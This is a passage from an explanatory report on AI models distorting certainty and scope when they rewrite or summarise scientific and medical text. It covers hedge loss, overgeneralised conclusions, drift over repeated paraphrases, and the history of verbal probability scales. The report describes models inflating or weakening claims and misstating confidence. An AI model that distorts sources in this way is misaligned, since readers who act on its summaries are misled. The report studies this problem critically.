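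Models might tilt toward certainty simply because a heavily hedged sentence has little room to become less certain. To test this, the researchers compared the least certain quarter of the originals with the most certain quarter. Four of the five models strengthened 50% to 75% of the least certain scientific findings. If lack of room were the whole explanation, the most certain findings should have weakened about as often, but the models weakened only 20% to 50% of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite even strengthened about 20% of the most certain findings. One of the original findings began "We show", and Gemini's paraphrase used the verb "prove" instead.

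The instructions may partly explain the lower rates in radiology. The prompt for paraphrasing science required the models to avoid copying phrases from the source, which encourages them to replace "may" with something else. The prompt for single radiology sentences had no such rule, and the one for patients required the model to preserve all clinical information and add no interpretation.

### Larger models

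The five models in the table are small or fairly old, so Belem and colleagues repeated the two tasks with the most distortion in each field on larger models. The "less certain" columns below are the total distortion rate minus the published share of upward shifts.

| Model | News: more certain | News: less certain | Radiology: more certain | Radiology: less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2% | 21.1% | 20.8% | 5.0% |
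| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.1% | 24.4% | 9.8% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6% | 25.2% | 19.9% | 9.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 26.7% | 11.4% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6% | 26.7% | 14.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

Anthropic's larger models did better than its smaller ones on news, but Claude Opus 4.7 still changed the certainty of 55.7% of the findings. GPT-5.4 distorted slightly more findings than the smaller GPT-5.4 nano did. In radiology, larger models were not consistently better.

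The table also shows that language models do not always exaggerate. GPT-5.4 weakened claims twice as often as it strengthened them when writing news, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 weakened more radiology sentences than it strengthened. Weakening a claim can also do harm, because a reader may not act on a firm warning if the summary makes it sound tentative. Anyone correcting for a model's tendency to strengthen or weaken claims would have to measure it for that model and task, because a correction that suits Gemini's news stories would make GPT-5.4's worse.

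### Five paraphrases in a row

Texts often go through several rewrites before someone uses them to make a decision. Belem and colleagues simulated this by having each model paraphrase its own output up to five times, then compared every version with the original sentence.

With scientific findings, nearly all of the change came in the first paraphrase. With radiology sentences, the change built up over repeated paraphrases, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had strengthened 20% of the sentences after one and 40% after five. The share of weakened sentences stayed roughly flat, below 15% for every model except Llama. If each paraphrase had strengthened another 20% of the sentences that were still unaffected, the total after five would have been 67% ($1-0.8^5$), so the process slowed down. A slowdown is plausible because many of the radiology sentences contained few hedges to lose.

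The radiology sentences had about three times as many hedges per hundred words as the scientific ones, which may help explain both why they kept changing and why the drift went one way. If a model is given only "effusions are present" to paraphrase, nothing in that text shows that the radiologist wrote "could be". The model might add a hedge by chance, but it has no information about which sentences need one. A simple precaution is to make each new version from the original document instead of the latest rewrite.

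Nobody seems to have run the same experiment with people paraphrasing one another, so it is unclear whether their paraphrases would drift in the same direction.

### Whole documents

A summary of a whole document can merge claims or leave them out, which makes certainty harder to compare. Belem and colleagues had the judge match each claim or sentence in 500 academic abstracts and 800 radiology reports with its counterpart, then compare their certainty. The models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the matched claims from the abstracts, and they strengthened claims 3 to 11 times as often as they weakened them. In the radiology reports, they changed the certainty of only 2% to 5% of the sentences.

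These results are weaker evidence than those for single sentences, because no independent annotators checked the matching procedure. The researchers tested the medical version on 160 pairs with known shifts, but they used the same pairs to improve its prompt. The method can also miss dropped warnings. If a paper says "the drug reduced pain" and adds two sentences later that the trial was tiny, a summary can copy the claim word for word and leave out the trial's size. Comparing the matched claims then shows no change, though the reader of the summary will be more confident than the reader of the paper.

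A summary can also drop the limits on who or what a finding applies to. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) looked for this in 4,900 summaries by ten models. They counted a conclusion as broadened if the summary turned a statement about particular patients into one about a whole category, the past tense into the present, or a description into a recommendation. One trial found that weekly dulaglutide, at two stated doses, improved blood sugar control over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes who were on certain other treatments or none. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug an effective and safe treatment for young people with type 2 diabetes, without mentioning dose or duration.

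Of 100 abstracts from medical journals, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this kind. The table shows how many of the summaries contained one when the prompt only asked for a summary, told the model to work step by step, or told it not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
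| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Newer models generally did worse than older ones, although the newest models tested date from early 2025 and are now several generations old. Some of the broadening is harmless. Scientists themselves often write that surgery "is associated" with fewer cancers after a study in which it "was associated" with fewer, and many readers would see no difference. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that a broad statement can be justified, but they argue that someone who asks for a summary should get the conclusion the source drew.

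Scope and certainty can change independently. Peters and Chin-Yee note that many of the broadened claims still contained hedges such as "may" and "suggests", so a check for missing hedges would not have caught them. Models also rank differently on the two measures. Llama 3.3 broadened conclusions the most, yet Belem and colleagues found no tendency towards greater certainty in its scientific rewrites. The Claude models stayed closest to the source in scope, but Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the certainty of three quarters of the findings it rewrote as news. The studies used different model versions and tasks, but a buyer shouldn't assume that a model that preserves one will preserve the other.

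### When the next reader is another model

In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) studied how summarising a text affects a decision based on it. They had a language model classify 74 long Japanese YouTube videos about health from their transcripts. One researcher had labelled 64 of the videos misleading and 10 sound. With the full transcripts, the model classified only 1 of the 64 misleading videos as sound. With summaries by Qwen2 7B, a small older model, it classified 32 of them as sound.

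Word counts don't support the obvious explanation that the summaries sounded more certain, because words expressing certainty and words expressing tentativeness both became rarer. Conversational hedges, such as the Japanese equivalents of "maybe", "kind of" and "I wonder", fell from about 46 per thousand words to 9. Formal hedges, such as "it is considered that", became more common, but by much less than conversational hedges fell. The summaries also used more technical and institutional terms. Wake and colleagues suggest that the summaries made a rambling, emotional talk resemble a competent medical explanation.

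Some of the lost hedges were probably verbal habits unrelated to the evidence, which a summary is meant to remove. But they may still have helped the classifier recognise the type of video. The sample is small, and the classifier was biased towards rejecting videos when it had the full transcripts. It rejected 6 of the 10 sound videos then, but only 2 when it had summaries. The summaries therefore moved its judgments towards "sound" in general, and because the sample contained so many misleading videos, its accuracy fell from 91% to 54%.

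### How people compare

Human writers also change the strength of claims. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press*, compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the research papers they described and 668 related news stories. Much of the exaggeration was already in the press releases, and exaggerated news was more common when the release was exaggerated. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, point out that scientists approve these releases and that the exaggerated ones did not attract more coverage. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, reported that universities' overstatements about causes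 became less common after the earlier research.

When a language model summarises health news, its source, such as a press release, may already be exaggerated, and even a faithful summary will repeat the exaggeration.

The models seem to do worse than people. When Belem and colleagues applied their judge to journalists' published stories about the 397 findings, it detected a change in certainty in 23.9% of them, compared with 44.3% to 75.3% for the five models. The comparison probably favours the journalists, because the researchers kept only findings whose news version earlier annotators had judged close to the original, which would tend to exclude the worst distortions. The journalists also had more context than a single sentence and were not told to rewrite it.

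In a closer comparison, Peters and Chin-Yee took 100 medical articles that experts had summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, and had GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4 (tested three times), ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarise the same articles. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. But specialists writing for other specialists are unusually careful, and university press releases might have been a better match for chatbot summaries.

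### Possible causes

One explanation is that models imitate the conventions of the genre they are asked to write in. When asked for news, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite used phrases like "Scientists have discovered", which leave no room for the original hedge. GPT-5.4 nano more often kept "We find" and the original verb, and it distorted less. Genre imitation is consistent with the higher rates for news, but it can't explain why plain paraphrases, which were supposed to keep the source's style, still changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of the findings.

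Shortening explains only part of the added certainty. Phrases like "may" and "the evidence suggests" are easy to cut, and shorter rewrites did inflate certainty more often. But when Belem and colleagues looked only at rewrites within one word of the original length, about half of the news versions still sounded more certain for several models.

The researchers also asked the models about each scientific claim and found no meaningful correlation (about −0.1) between whether a model treated a claim as true and how much its rewrite strengthened that claim. If this result holds up, readers can't take inflated certainty as a sign that the model has independent grounds for the claim.

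The most popular explanation is post-training. Annotators and reward models tend to mark down hedged answers, as the previous section described, so training could teach a model to drop hedges wherever it finds them. Peters and Chin-Yee propose this explanation for their results. It is plausible, but the evidence comes from models answering questions, and neither research team compared rewrites from the same model before and after post-training. GPT-5.4's results also show that a post-trained model can lean towards caution when it writes news. If post-training is responsible, its effect must depend on how each developer does it.

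### Instructions and other remedies

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to preserve uncertainty. Belem and colleagues added three sentences to their prompts one after another, telling the model to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate, and to preserve the original's degree of certainty. With all three in place, average distortion fell from 64.3% to 41.9% in news rewriting and from 50.6% to 40.1% in scientific paraphrases. The first two sentences lowered the rate but didn't change the imbalance between upward and downward shifts in certainty. The third brought the shifts roughly into balance.

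Rewrites that overstate and understate confidence equally often can still lead readers to wrong decisions. Suppose ten claims each deserve a probability of 60%, and a rewrite makes two of them sound like 80% and two like 40%. The average is still 60%. But a reader who acts above 70% will act on two claims she should have left alone, and a reader who acts above 50% will ignore two she should have acted on. Around 40% of the rewrites were still distorted, and a reader can't tell from the text which ones.

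General instructions to be accurate are riskier. In Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, telling models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of an overgeneralised conclusion, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception (see the table above). Models don't reliably keep to narrow editing instructions either. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked models to correct only the grammar of human essays and found that the edits still changed the meaning significantly. In the same paper, people who relied heavily on a model produced nearly 70% more essays that took no side on the question they had been set.

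Some users can also lower a model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. The two main studies had conflicting results on whether this helps. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. Belem and colleagues found 9% to 20% more certainty distortion at 0 than at their usual setting, mostly toward greater certainty, which suggests that random sampling is not the only cause of distortion. The studies measured different things with different models, so they may both be right, but no setting is clearly safe for a user who cares about both scope and certainty.

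A more promising approach is to check each rewrite against its source. Belem and colleagues suggest producing several candidates and having a second model reject those that change the certainty, and also training models on rewrites that preserve it. They tested neither idea. A checking model would make mistakes, but unlike an instruction that only balances the errors, it would at least address individual sentences.

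### Do numbers survive better than hedges?

No published experiment seems to have directly compared whether "a 30% chance" survives a summary better than "possibly". A changed number is a plain error that is easy to check against the source, whereas a change from "may" to "can" might go unnoticed. But a summary for the general public is likely to leave numbers out. A researcher could write each finding in both forms, have a model summarise them, and ask readers what probability they take from each summary.

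The closest evidence comes from summaries of clinical trials. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 200 trials for doctors, patients and insurers, with instructions to use only the trial record. One annotator graded 51 of the summaries from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). Numerical results such as percentages and effect sizes averaged 2.29, and statistical claims such as significance and confidence intervals averaged 2.73. Statements that went beyond the trial data scored worse, averaging 1.55. The summaries did not always report numbers faithfully, but we can't tell from these grades whether they preserved hedges better or worse.

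The most frequent type of broadening that Peters and Chin-Yee found also removes quantities, since it replaces a statement about a specified or counted group with one about a whole category. One of Belem and colleagues' examples shows how a number can disappear without much effect on certainty. In the original text, 4.7% of trial patients on one anticoagulant had stopped treatment because of bleeding, compared with 1.7% on the alternative. The rewrite said that "significantly more" patients on the first drug had to stop. The judge scored this as half a step less certain than the original, on a scale from two steps less certain to two steps more certain. A patient who would accept one extra percentage point of bleeding risk for a better drug, but not five, could have used the original figures, which differ by three points, to decide. The rewrite omits the size of the difference.

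## What is lost when a probability is put into words?

A rewrite often replaces a percentage with a word such as "likely", and each reader then has to guess what number the writer had in mind. Intelligence analysts have argued since 1951 about how much is lost this way, and climate scientists took up the question around 2000. A chatbot that explains a forecast also has to choose between a word and a number.

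### What Kent's colleagues had agreed to

In March 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". *Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964) recounts how differently people understood the phrase. A few days after the estimate appeared, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Kent what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled his questioner, who had assumed much lower odds, as had his staff. Kent then asked the other members of the Board of National Estimates what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. They had worked over the text together, and their disagreement shook Kent more than the State Department's misreading.

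Kent and Foster tried to fix the vocabulary. They began with eleven phrases and attached odds to each, but the distinctions were finer than the evidence could support or a reader could pick up. They then started from the numbers and settled on five bands:

- almost certain: 93%, give or take about 6 points
- probable: 75%, give or take about 12
- chances about even: 50%, give or take about 10
- probably not: 30%, give or take about 10
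- almost certainly not: 7%, give or take about 5

Kent and his colleagues reserved "possible" for events that analysts could neither rule out nor put odds on, and they banned modifying it with words such as "serious" and "distinct". Kent wrote that in a race with ten horses, it is possible for any of them, even the one with three legs, to win.

Some colleagues pinned the chart to the wall and others laughed at it. People kept adding synonyms, and "we believe" came to count as "probable". Few readers outside the agency would have guessed that "we believe" meant about 75%. Kent recalled that the phrase probably came from the agency's director, General Smith, and asked who was going to tell a director that his wording was not permitted. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, by Wark, surveyed how people understood such terms and found general agreement on "probable" and its equivalents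 but much disagreement on other terms. The CIA's later introduction to Kent's essay acknowledges that his efforts to quantify "did not prevail".

The best-known example of this loss comes from 1961, when the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed an early version of a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles in Cuba and reported that it had a "fair chance" of success. The general who led the review later said that his group had meant odds of roughly three to one against. President Kennedy seems to have understood something more hopeful. The landing was later moved to the Bay of Pigs, where it failed. "Fair chance" gave Kennedy no way to tell that his advisers expected the plan they reviewed to fail, though nobody can know whether a number would have changed his mind.

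### Three official scales

Governments and scientific bodies have since adopted scales like Kent's. US intelligence agencies use the one in Intelligence Community Directive 203, British agencies use the Probability Yardstick, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has its own.

| US intelligence | UK intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance: 1–5% | remote chance: up to 5% | exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
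| very unlikely: 5–20% | highly unlikely: 10–20% | very unlikely: 0–10% |
| unlikely: 20–45% | unlikely: 25–35% | unlikely: 0–33% |
| roughly even chance: 45–55% | realistic possibility: 40–50% | about as likely as not: 33–66% |
| likely: 55–80% | likely: 55–75% | likely: 66–100% |
| very likely: 80–95% | highly likely: 80–90% | very likely: 90–100% |
| almost certain: 95–99% | almost certain: 95% or more | virtually certain: 99–100% |

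An event with a 40% chance is "unlikely" to an American analyst, a "realistic possibility" to a British one and "about as likely as not" to a climate scientist. The British scale leaves gaps between its probability ranges, so it has no term for a computer model's estimate of 78%. A language model trained on documents from all three groups has been exposed to three official meanings of "unlikely", as well as its informal ones.

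A scale loses some information even if the reader knows it by heart, but usually not much. Stating $x$ when the true chance is $p$ adds $(x-p)^2$ to the expected Brier score. If the probabilities are spread evenly over a band of width $w$ and the reader always assumes the middle, the average addition is

$$\frac{w^2}{12}.$$

For the American "unlikely", which is 25 points wide, the addition is about 0.005. If the writer means 65%, as Kent did, and the reader takes the phrase to mean 20%, as the most sceptical member of his board did, the misunderstanding adds $0.45^2$, or about 0.20, roughly forty times as much.

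The same is true of the 200 hospital patients from the earlier example. On the American scale, the patients with a 10% chance of returning are "very unlikely" to return and those with a 40% chance are "unlikely" to. A reader with the key would take these to mean 12.5% and 32.5%. The Brier score rises only from 0.165 to 0.168, and the hospitals that offer phone calls, home visits or home nursing all make the same decisions as with the model's numbers.

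Verbal bands are more harmful when a decision threshold falls inside them. Richardson estimated the threshold for gritting winter roads at 12.5%, which is in the middle of "very unlikely". An orchard owner who should act above 2% learns almost nothing from "almost no chance", which covers 1% to 5%.

### What readers make of the words

Most readers don't have the key that defines each probability word to hand when they read a forecast. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por (2009) gave members of the public sentences from the panel's reports and asked what probability each one conveyed. People consistently put the probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Their answers also varied, and were related to their politics and their beliefs about climate change. When a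 forecast uses a word for a probability, readers can therefore interpret it to fit what they already think.

As a remedy, they tested printing the numerical range beside the word. People who saw the range distinguished better between the terms, agreed more with one another and came closer to the panel's meaning, whatever their politics. Budescu and colleagues found the same pattern in 2014 with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. Even with the range, readers' interpretations still differed from the panel's.

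The error towards 50% does the most harm at the ends of the scale. Suppose engineers judge that a dam has a 3% chance of failing and write "very unlikely", but the town council takes this to mean 25%. If evacuation is worthwhile above 10%, the council will evacuate the town when the engineers' estimate doesn't justify it. If the engineers think failure is 97% likely and the council understands 75%, it will evacuate despite the error. An organisation whose thresholds lie below 50% may therefore not notice the error for years if its analysts mostly warn about likely events.

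### Mathematicians and poets

Kent called the two sides of the argument "mathematicians" and "poets", and did not hide which he preferred.

The mathematicians' main argument for numbers is that people can check them. Nobody can compute a Brier score for "a serious possibility", so an agency that reports in such phrases can't learn whether its analysts are overconfident. Fischhoff cites a US National Research Council report that recommended that analysts routinely give probabilities precise enough to test against events. He adds that the event has to be precise too. In a "likely" chance of "economic insecurity", both the probability and the event are vague, and a percentage would make only the probability precise.

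Numbers may also change what decision-makers do. In survey experiments with national security professionals, Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser (2017, *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*) found that those who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information. Critics had long warned of the opposite, that a percentage would make officials rash by making a guess look scientific. The decisions were hypothetical and had no real consequences, but the result shifts the burden of proof onto those who say that numbers encourage recklessness.

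The same experiments also gave some support to those who prefer words. When the professionals estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those with the worst judgment. This suggests that an agency could benefit from giving its readers numbers but still be harmed by requiring untrained analysts to produce them. The researchers thought training might correct the problem. Such training requires scoring the analysts' estimates, which can only be done if they are numerical.

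Analysts' most common objection to numerical probabilities is false precision. The 2007 American estimate on Iraq omitted "precise numerical ratings" because they would imply more rigour than the analysts intended. The objection has some merit, since an analyst who says 63% invites the reader to suppose that 60% would have been wrong. But the analyst could say "between 50% and 75%", which is more honest than 63% and still more informative than "likely". Fischhoff replies that somebody has to supply a number before acting, and if the analyst won't, the reader must guess.

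The tastes of writers and readers also matter. One of Kent's opponents defended phrases like "may well" and "distinctly possible" for when an analyst has a hunch but not enough evidence to write "probably". Kent thought this was a way to "say something without saying it". But he conceded that there are probably as many poets among readers as among writers, and that a poet will not notice the care with which a mathematician chose a term. Fischhoff says it is only human for experts to prefer using words, even when they receive numbers, but that doing so puts their preferences above decision-makers' needs.

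He also doubts that percentages are too hard for the public. The numeracy tests that people fail mostly involve abstract calculations. When a 70% chance of rain confuses people, they seem to have a sense of what 70% means but not know whether it refers to the share of the day, the share of the area or the chance of any measurable rain at the weather station. In the United States it is the last of these. Describing the event more clearly would help more than replacing 70% with "likely".

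The reluctance to be scored is harder to argue against, because it can be rational. An official who gave a 30% chance to something that then happened may have been right to do so, but will find the number harder to defend at a hearing than "a realistic possibility". Fischhoff accepts that experts need protection before they will be candid, and that without it they may expect employers to reward bravado or waffling. An AI system has no career to protect, but the company that built it has a reputation, and the staff who pass on its forecasts have the same worries as Kent's colleagues.

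### Likelihood and confidence

Readers can also be unsure whether a word refers to a likelihood or to the strength of the evidence. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer placed processed meat in its top category of carcinogens, and many people took this to mean that the danger was very large. The category records whether something can cause cancer, not how much cancer it causes.

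Institutions have tried to separate confidence from likelihood by giving confidence its own vocabulary. British analysts have an Analytical Confidence Rating to use alongside the Yardstick. The IPCC grades its confidence from "very low" to "very high", and under the American directive, analysts should not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Otherwise, a reader who sees "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" could take "high confidence" as a reason to lower the odds further. It should mean that new evidence will probably not move the estimate much. People often blur this distinction in ordinary English, where "I'm fairly confident it will rain" is a forecast of rain.

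### Which words do language models choose?

In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested whether language models can put both the likelihood and the uncertainty of a forecast into words. They simulated a forecasting system that reports its result as 100 slightly different probabilities, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12. The language model had to choose one of seven likelihood terms, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven uncertainty terms, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". The simulated forecasts covered every combination of ten levels of likelihood and ten levels of uncertainty. The prompts presented them as predictions about floods, cancer, drug reactions, bets, restaurants or the northern lights.

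The resulting scores, which the researchers call calibration, do not compare probabilities with outcomes. They measure whether the model's words keep the right order. If a model writes "unlikely" for 35% and "likely" for 25%, that pair counts against it. The share of pairs in the right order is then multiplied by a penalty for unused words:

$$\text{score}=\frac{J}{J_{\max}}\times\frac{\ln g}{\ln 7},$$

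where $J$ counts the correctly ordered pairs (ties count half), $J_{\max}$ is the largest possible count and $g$ is the number of different words the model used. *Consistency* is how often the model chose the same word when it saw the same forecast again.

| Model | Likelihood: order | Uncertainty: order | Likelihood: consistency | Uncertainty: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
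| Qwen3 32B | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.49 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 used one fixed word for each level of likelihood, whatever the topic, and its words fell on average within about 8 points of the middle of published reference ranges. Seven of the other eight models were off by 24 to 41 points. All nine tended to overstate the likelihood, though GPT-5.4 did so by only about one point. Six of the nine have between four and eight billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, so the poor results further down the table are weak evidence about the models most people use.

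Every model did badly on uncertainty, and most kept to a few moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain". Giving the models the central probability and the hypothetical sample size instead of 100 raw values did not help. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that the models have difficulty putting a known quantity into words, rather than working out the statistics.

The evidence on uncertainty is weaker than it appears from the scores, for several reasons, one of which is that the scoring penalizes unused words. A model that uses only two of the seven terms, always in the right order, can score no more than $\ln 2/\ln 7$, or 0.36. GPT-5.4's 0.37 could therefore come from either a cautious vocabulary or confusion, and the researchers acknowledge that their score may penalize appropriate restraint.

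The unused words may also have been unsuitable. The simulated sample sizes ran from 50 to 950, and the standard deviation of the 100 probabilities is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{k+1}}$$

for a central probability $p$ and sample size $k$. Even the least certain forecasts in the test had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points. Few people would call such a forecast "completely uncertain", so a sensible model might never use the term.

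The score also depends on how uncertainty is measured. The main score ranks forecasts by sample size alone, so it treats a forecast of 5% with a sample size of 50 as more uncertain than one of 45% with a sample size of 150. Yet the first has a smaller standard deviation, about 3.5 points compared with about 4. When the researchers ranked forecasts by variance instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

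Supplying the sample size does not solve the problem either. A likelihood always falls between 0% and 100%, so a model can place 85% on the scale without seeing any other forecast, but a sample size has no upper limit. A model that sees 450 in a single prompt can't know that the test's sample sizes stop at 950, and neither could a person. A fairer test would give the model a key, as the IPCC does for its likelihood terms, and check whether the model followed it.

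A 2025 study by Jackson and colleagues, cited by Cerda-Mardini and colleagues, found that language models were less likely to explain a probability when the medical scenario was severe or the user sounded anxious. People in these situations often have the most important decisions to make.

### Do a model's hedges mean anything?

The simulated forecasts came from outside the language model, but a chatbot answering a question has to describe its own confidence, and it might use words with meanings of its own. If it always wrote "perhaps" when it was 90% sure, it would mislead new readers. A reader who kept records could learn to translate its words, as could a reader of the editor who wrote "no concern" for 10%.

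Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether each of 13 models has its own consistent meanings for hedges. They asked each model questions from 11 datasets and estimated its confidence in each sentence as the share of further sampled answers that did not contradict that sentence. For each hedge, they averaged these estimates across the sentences containing it. If a model wrote "I think" in 40 sentences and, on average, 70% of the further answers did not contradict them, "I think" meant 70% for that model on that dataset.

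The dictionaries worked tolerably well on new questions from the same dataset, with average errors between 0.08 and 0.16. On other datasets, the errors rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. A hospital that learned what a chatbot's "probably" meant on drug questions could therefore badly misjudge the chatbot's confidence if it applied the same translation to questions about billing rules. Much of a hedge's meaning seems to depend on the difficulty of the dataset. For many models, the same hedge corresponded to higher confidence on datasets where the model was more accurate.

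The hedges also differed little in meaning. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the standard deviation of the hedges' meanings within a dataset was only 8% of their average. This partly explains its low error, because a dictionary of hedges is easy to get roughly right when they all mean nearly the same thing. Larger models used hedges more consistently than smaller ones but did not distinguish their meanings more clearly.

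The order of the models' hedges was only weakly consistent from one dataset to the next. The rank correlation between datasets, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.27 for Qwen3 32B and 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The correlations were much higher, at 0.88 and 0.86, when the absence of a hedge was counted as one of the terms, as Liu and Cohan had done. For these models, a reader can learn something from whether an answer contains a hedge, but not much from which hedge it is. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, the training method that picks each hedge from a table, was designed to make the choice of hedge consistent.

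These results equate confidence with consistency, which fails when a model repeats the same mistake. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) instead compares how confident answers sound to people with whether they are right. The researchers had workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk rate how confident thousands of hedged answers sounded, from 0 to 100, and trained a small program to predict the ratings. They then used the program to score how confident models' answers sounded on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions. The table compares ordinary answers, answers from models told to hedge when unsure, and confidence stated as a number.

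| Model | ECE: ordinary | ECE: told to hedge | ECE: number | AUROC: ordinary | AUROC: told to hedge | AUROC: number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

Claude Sonnet 4's hedges separated right answers from wrong ones well once the prompt asked for hedges, but its numerical estimates did no better than chance. GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern. Whether words or numbers convey uncertainty better therefore has no general answer for language models of that generation, and anyone choosing between them has to test the model in question. A number is easier to read and score than a hedge, but a user who asks for one may get a worse estimate from the same model.

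Two details of the method make hedges look better at conveying confidence than they are. Refusals to answer count as zero confidence in the AUROC figures, so a model can improve its score by declining more questions as well as by choosing better words. The human ratings also showed less disagreement than real readers would, because Tao and colleagues discarded any rating more than one standard deviation from the average of their most careful workers. About a quarter of the 50,000 ratings remained. This was a reasonable way to remove careless work, but it also removed genuine differences in interpretation like those Kent found on his own board. The researchers themselves say that "I believe the answer is apple" could fairly mean 30% or 70%.

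### AI in an intelligence briefing

In an intelligence service, the decision-maker may never see a model's output directly. An analyst combines it with other sources and writes a judgment in the official vocabulary. In *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) studied this handoff for the Alan Turing Institute, at the request of Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. They use the term *AI-enriched intelligence* for any insight that comes partly or wholly from machine learning. They interviewed 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials, and ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to election-security assessments based on an imaginary classifier's output.

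British intelligence services have a particular reason to care about lost caveats, because the Butler Review of 2004 found that several key judgments before the Iraq war did not reflect the limits of the intelligence behind them. Hughes and colleagues argue that AI could make such limits harder to see, because one model's output may become another's input and because analysts may not be able to tell how a model reached its result. Error rates also go out of date. Hughes and colleagues cite a study in which 91% of machine learning models got worse over time as the data changed.

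The officials generally trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. They were more willing to rely on it when a non-AI source agreed, and they wanted strong assurance about a system before using it for important decisions. Their technical knowledge varied greatly. They expressed these attitudes in a simulation, knowing that researchers were watching, so the results don't show whether they would have made good decisions. Wanting a second source is sensible if it doesn't rely on the same evidence as the first.

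Hughes and colleagues leave the analysts responsible for judging a system's accuracy and error rates. They recommend presenting the result in layers: an assessment that readers with no technical background can understand, and details of the system's performance and limits for anyone who asks. They also recommend standard terms for AI-related caveats, guidance on when to mention that AI was involved, and short optional briefings before high-stakes meetings.

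Layers would preserve a lot of information that the Yardstick discards. Suppose a classifier gives a 78% chance that a network of accounts belongs to a foreign state, and the analyst, who has weaker evidence from elsewhere, writes "likely". An official who needs to be 70% sure before expelling a diplomat can't tell from that word whether the case is strong enough, since the British "likely" runs from 55% to 75%. With the second layer, she can ask for the 78%, how often the classifier has been right at that level, and why the analyst went lower. Putting the analyst's own range next to the word, as in Budescu's experiments, would give her part of the answer without her having to ask.

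There is still little direct evidence about what analysts need from an AI system. Dreslin and Baweja (2025) review the research in *Yes, No, Maybe So*, a report from the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, and say it is unclear how analysts interpret the uncertainty that such systems express. In one of the studies they review, Dhami and colleagues compared words with visual displays in intelligence analysis. Analysts were slightly more sensitive to the words, but they were inconsistent whichever format they were given.

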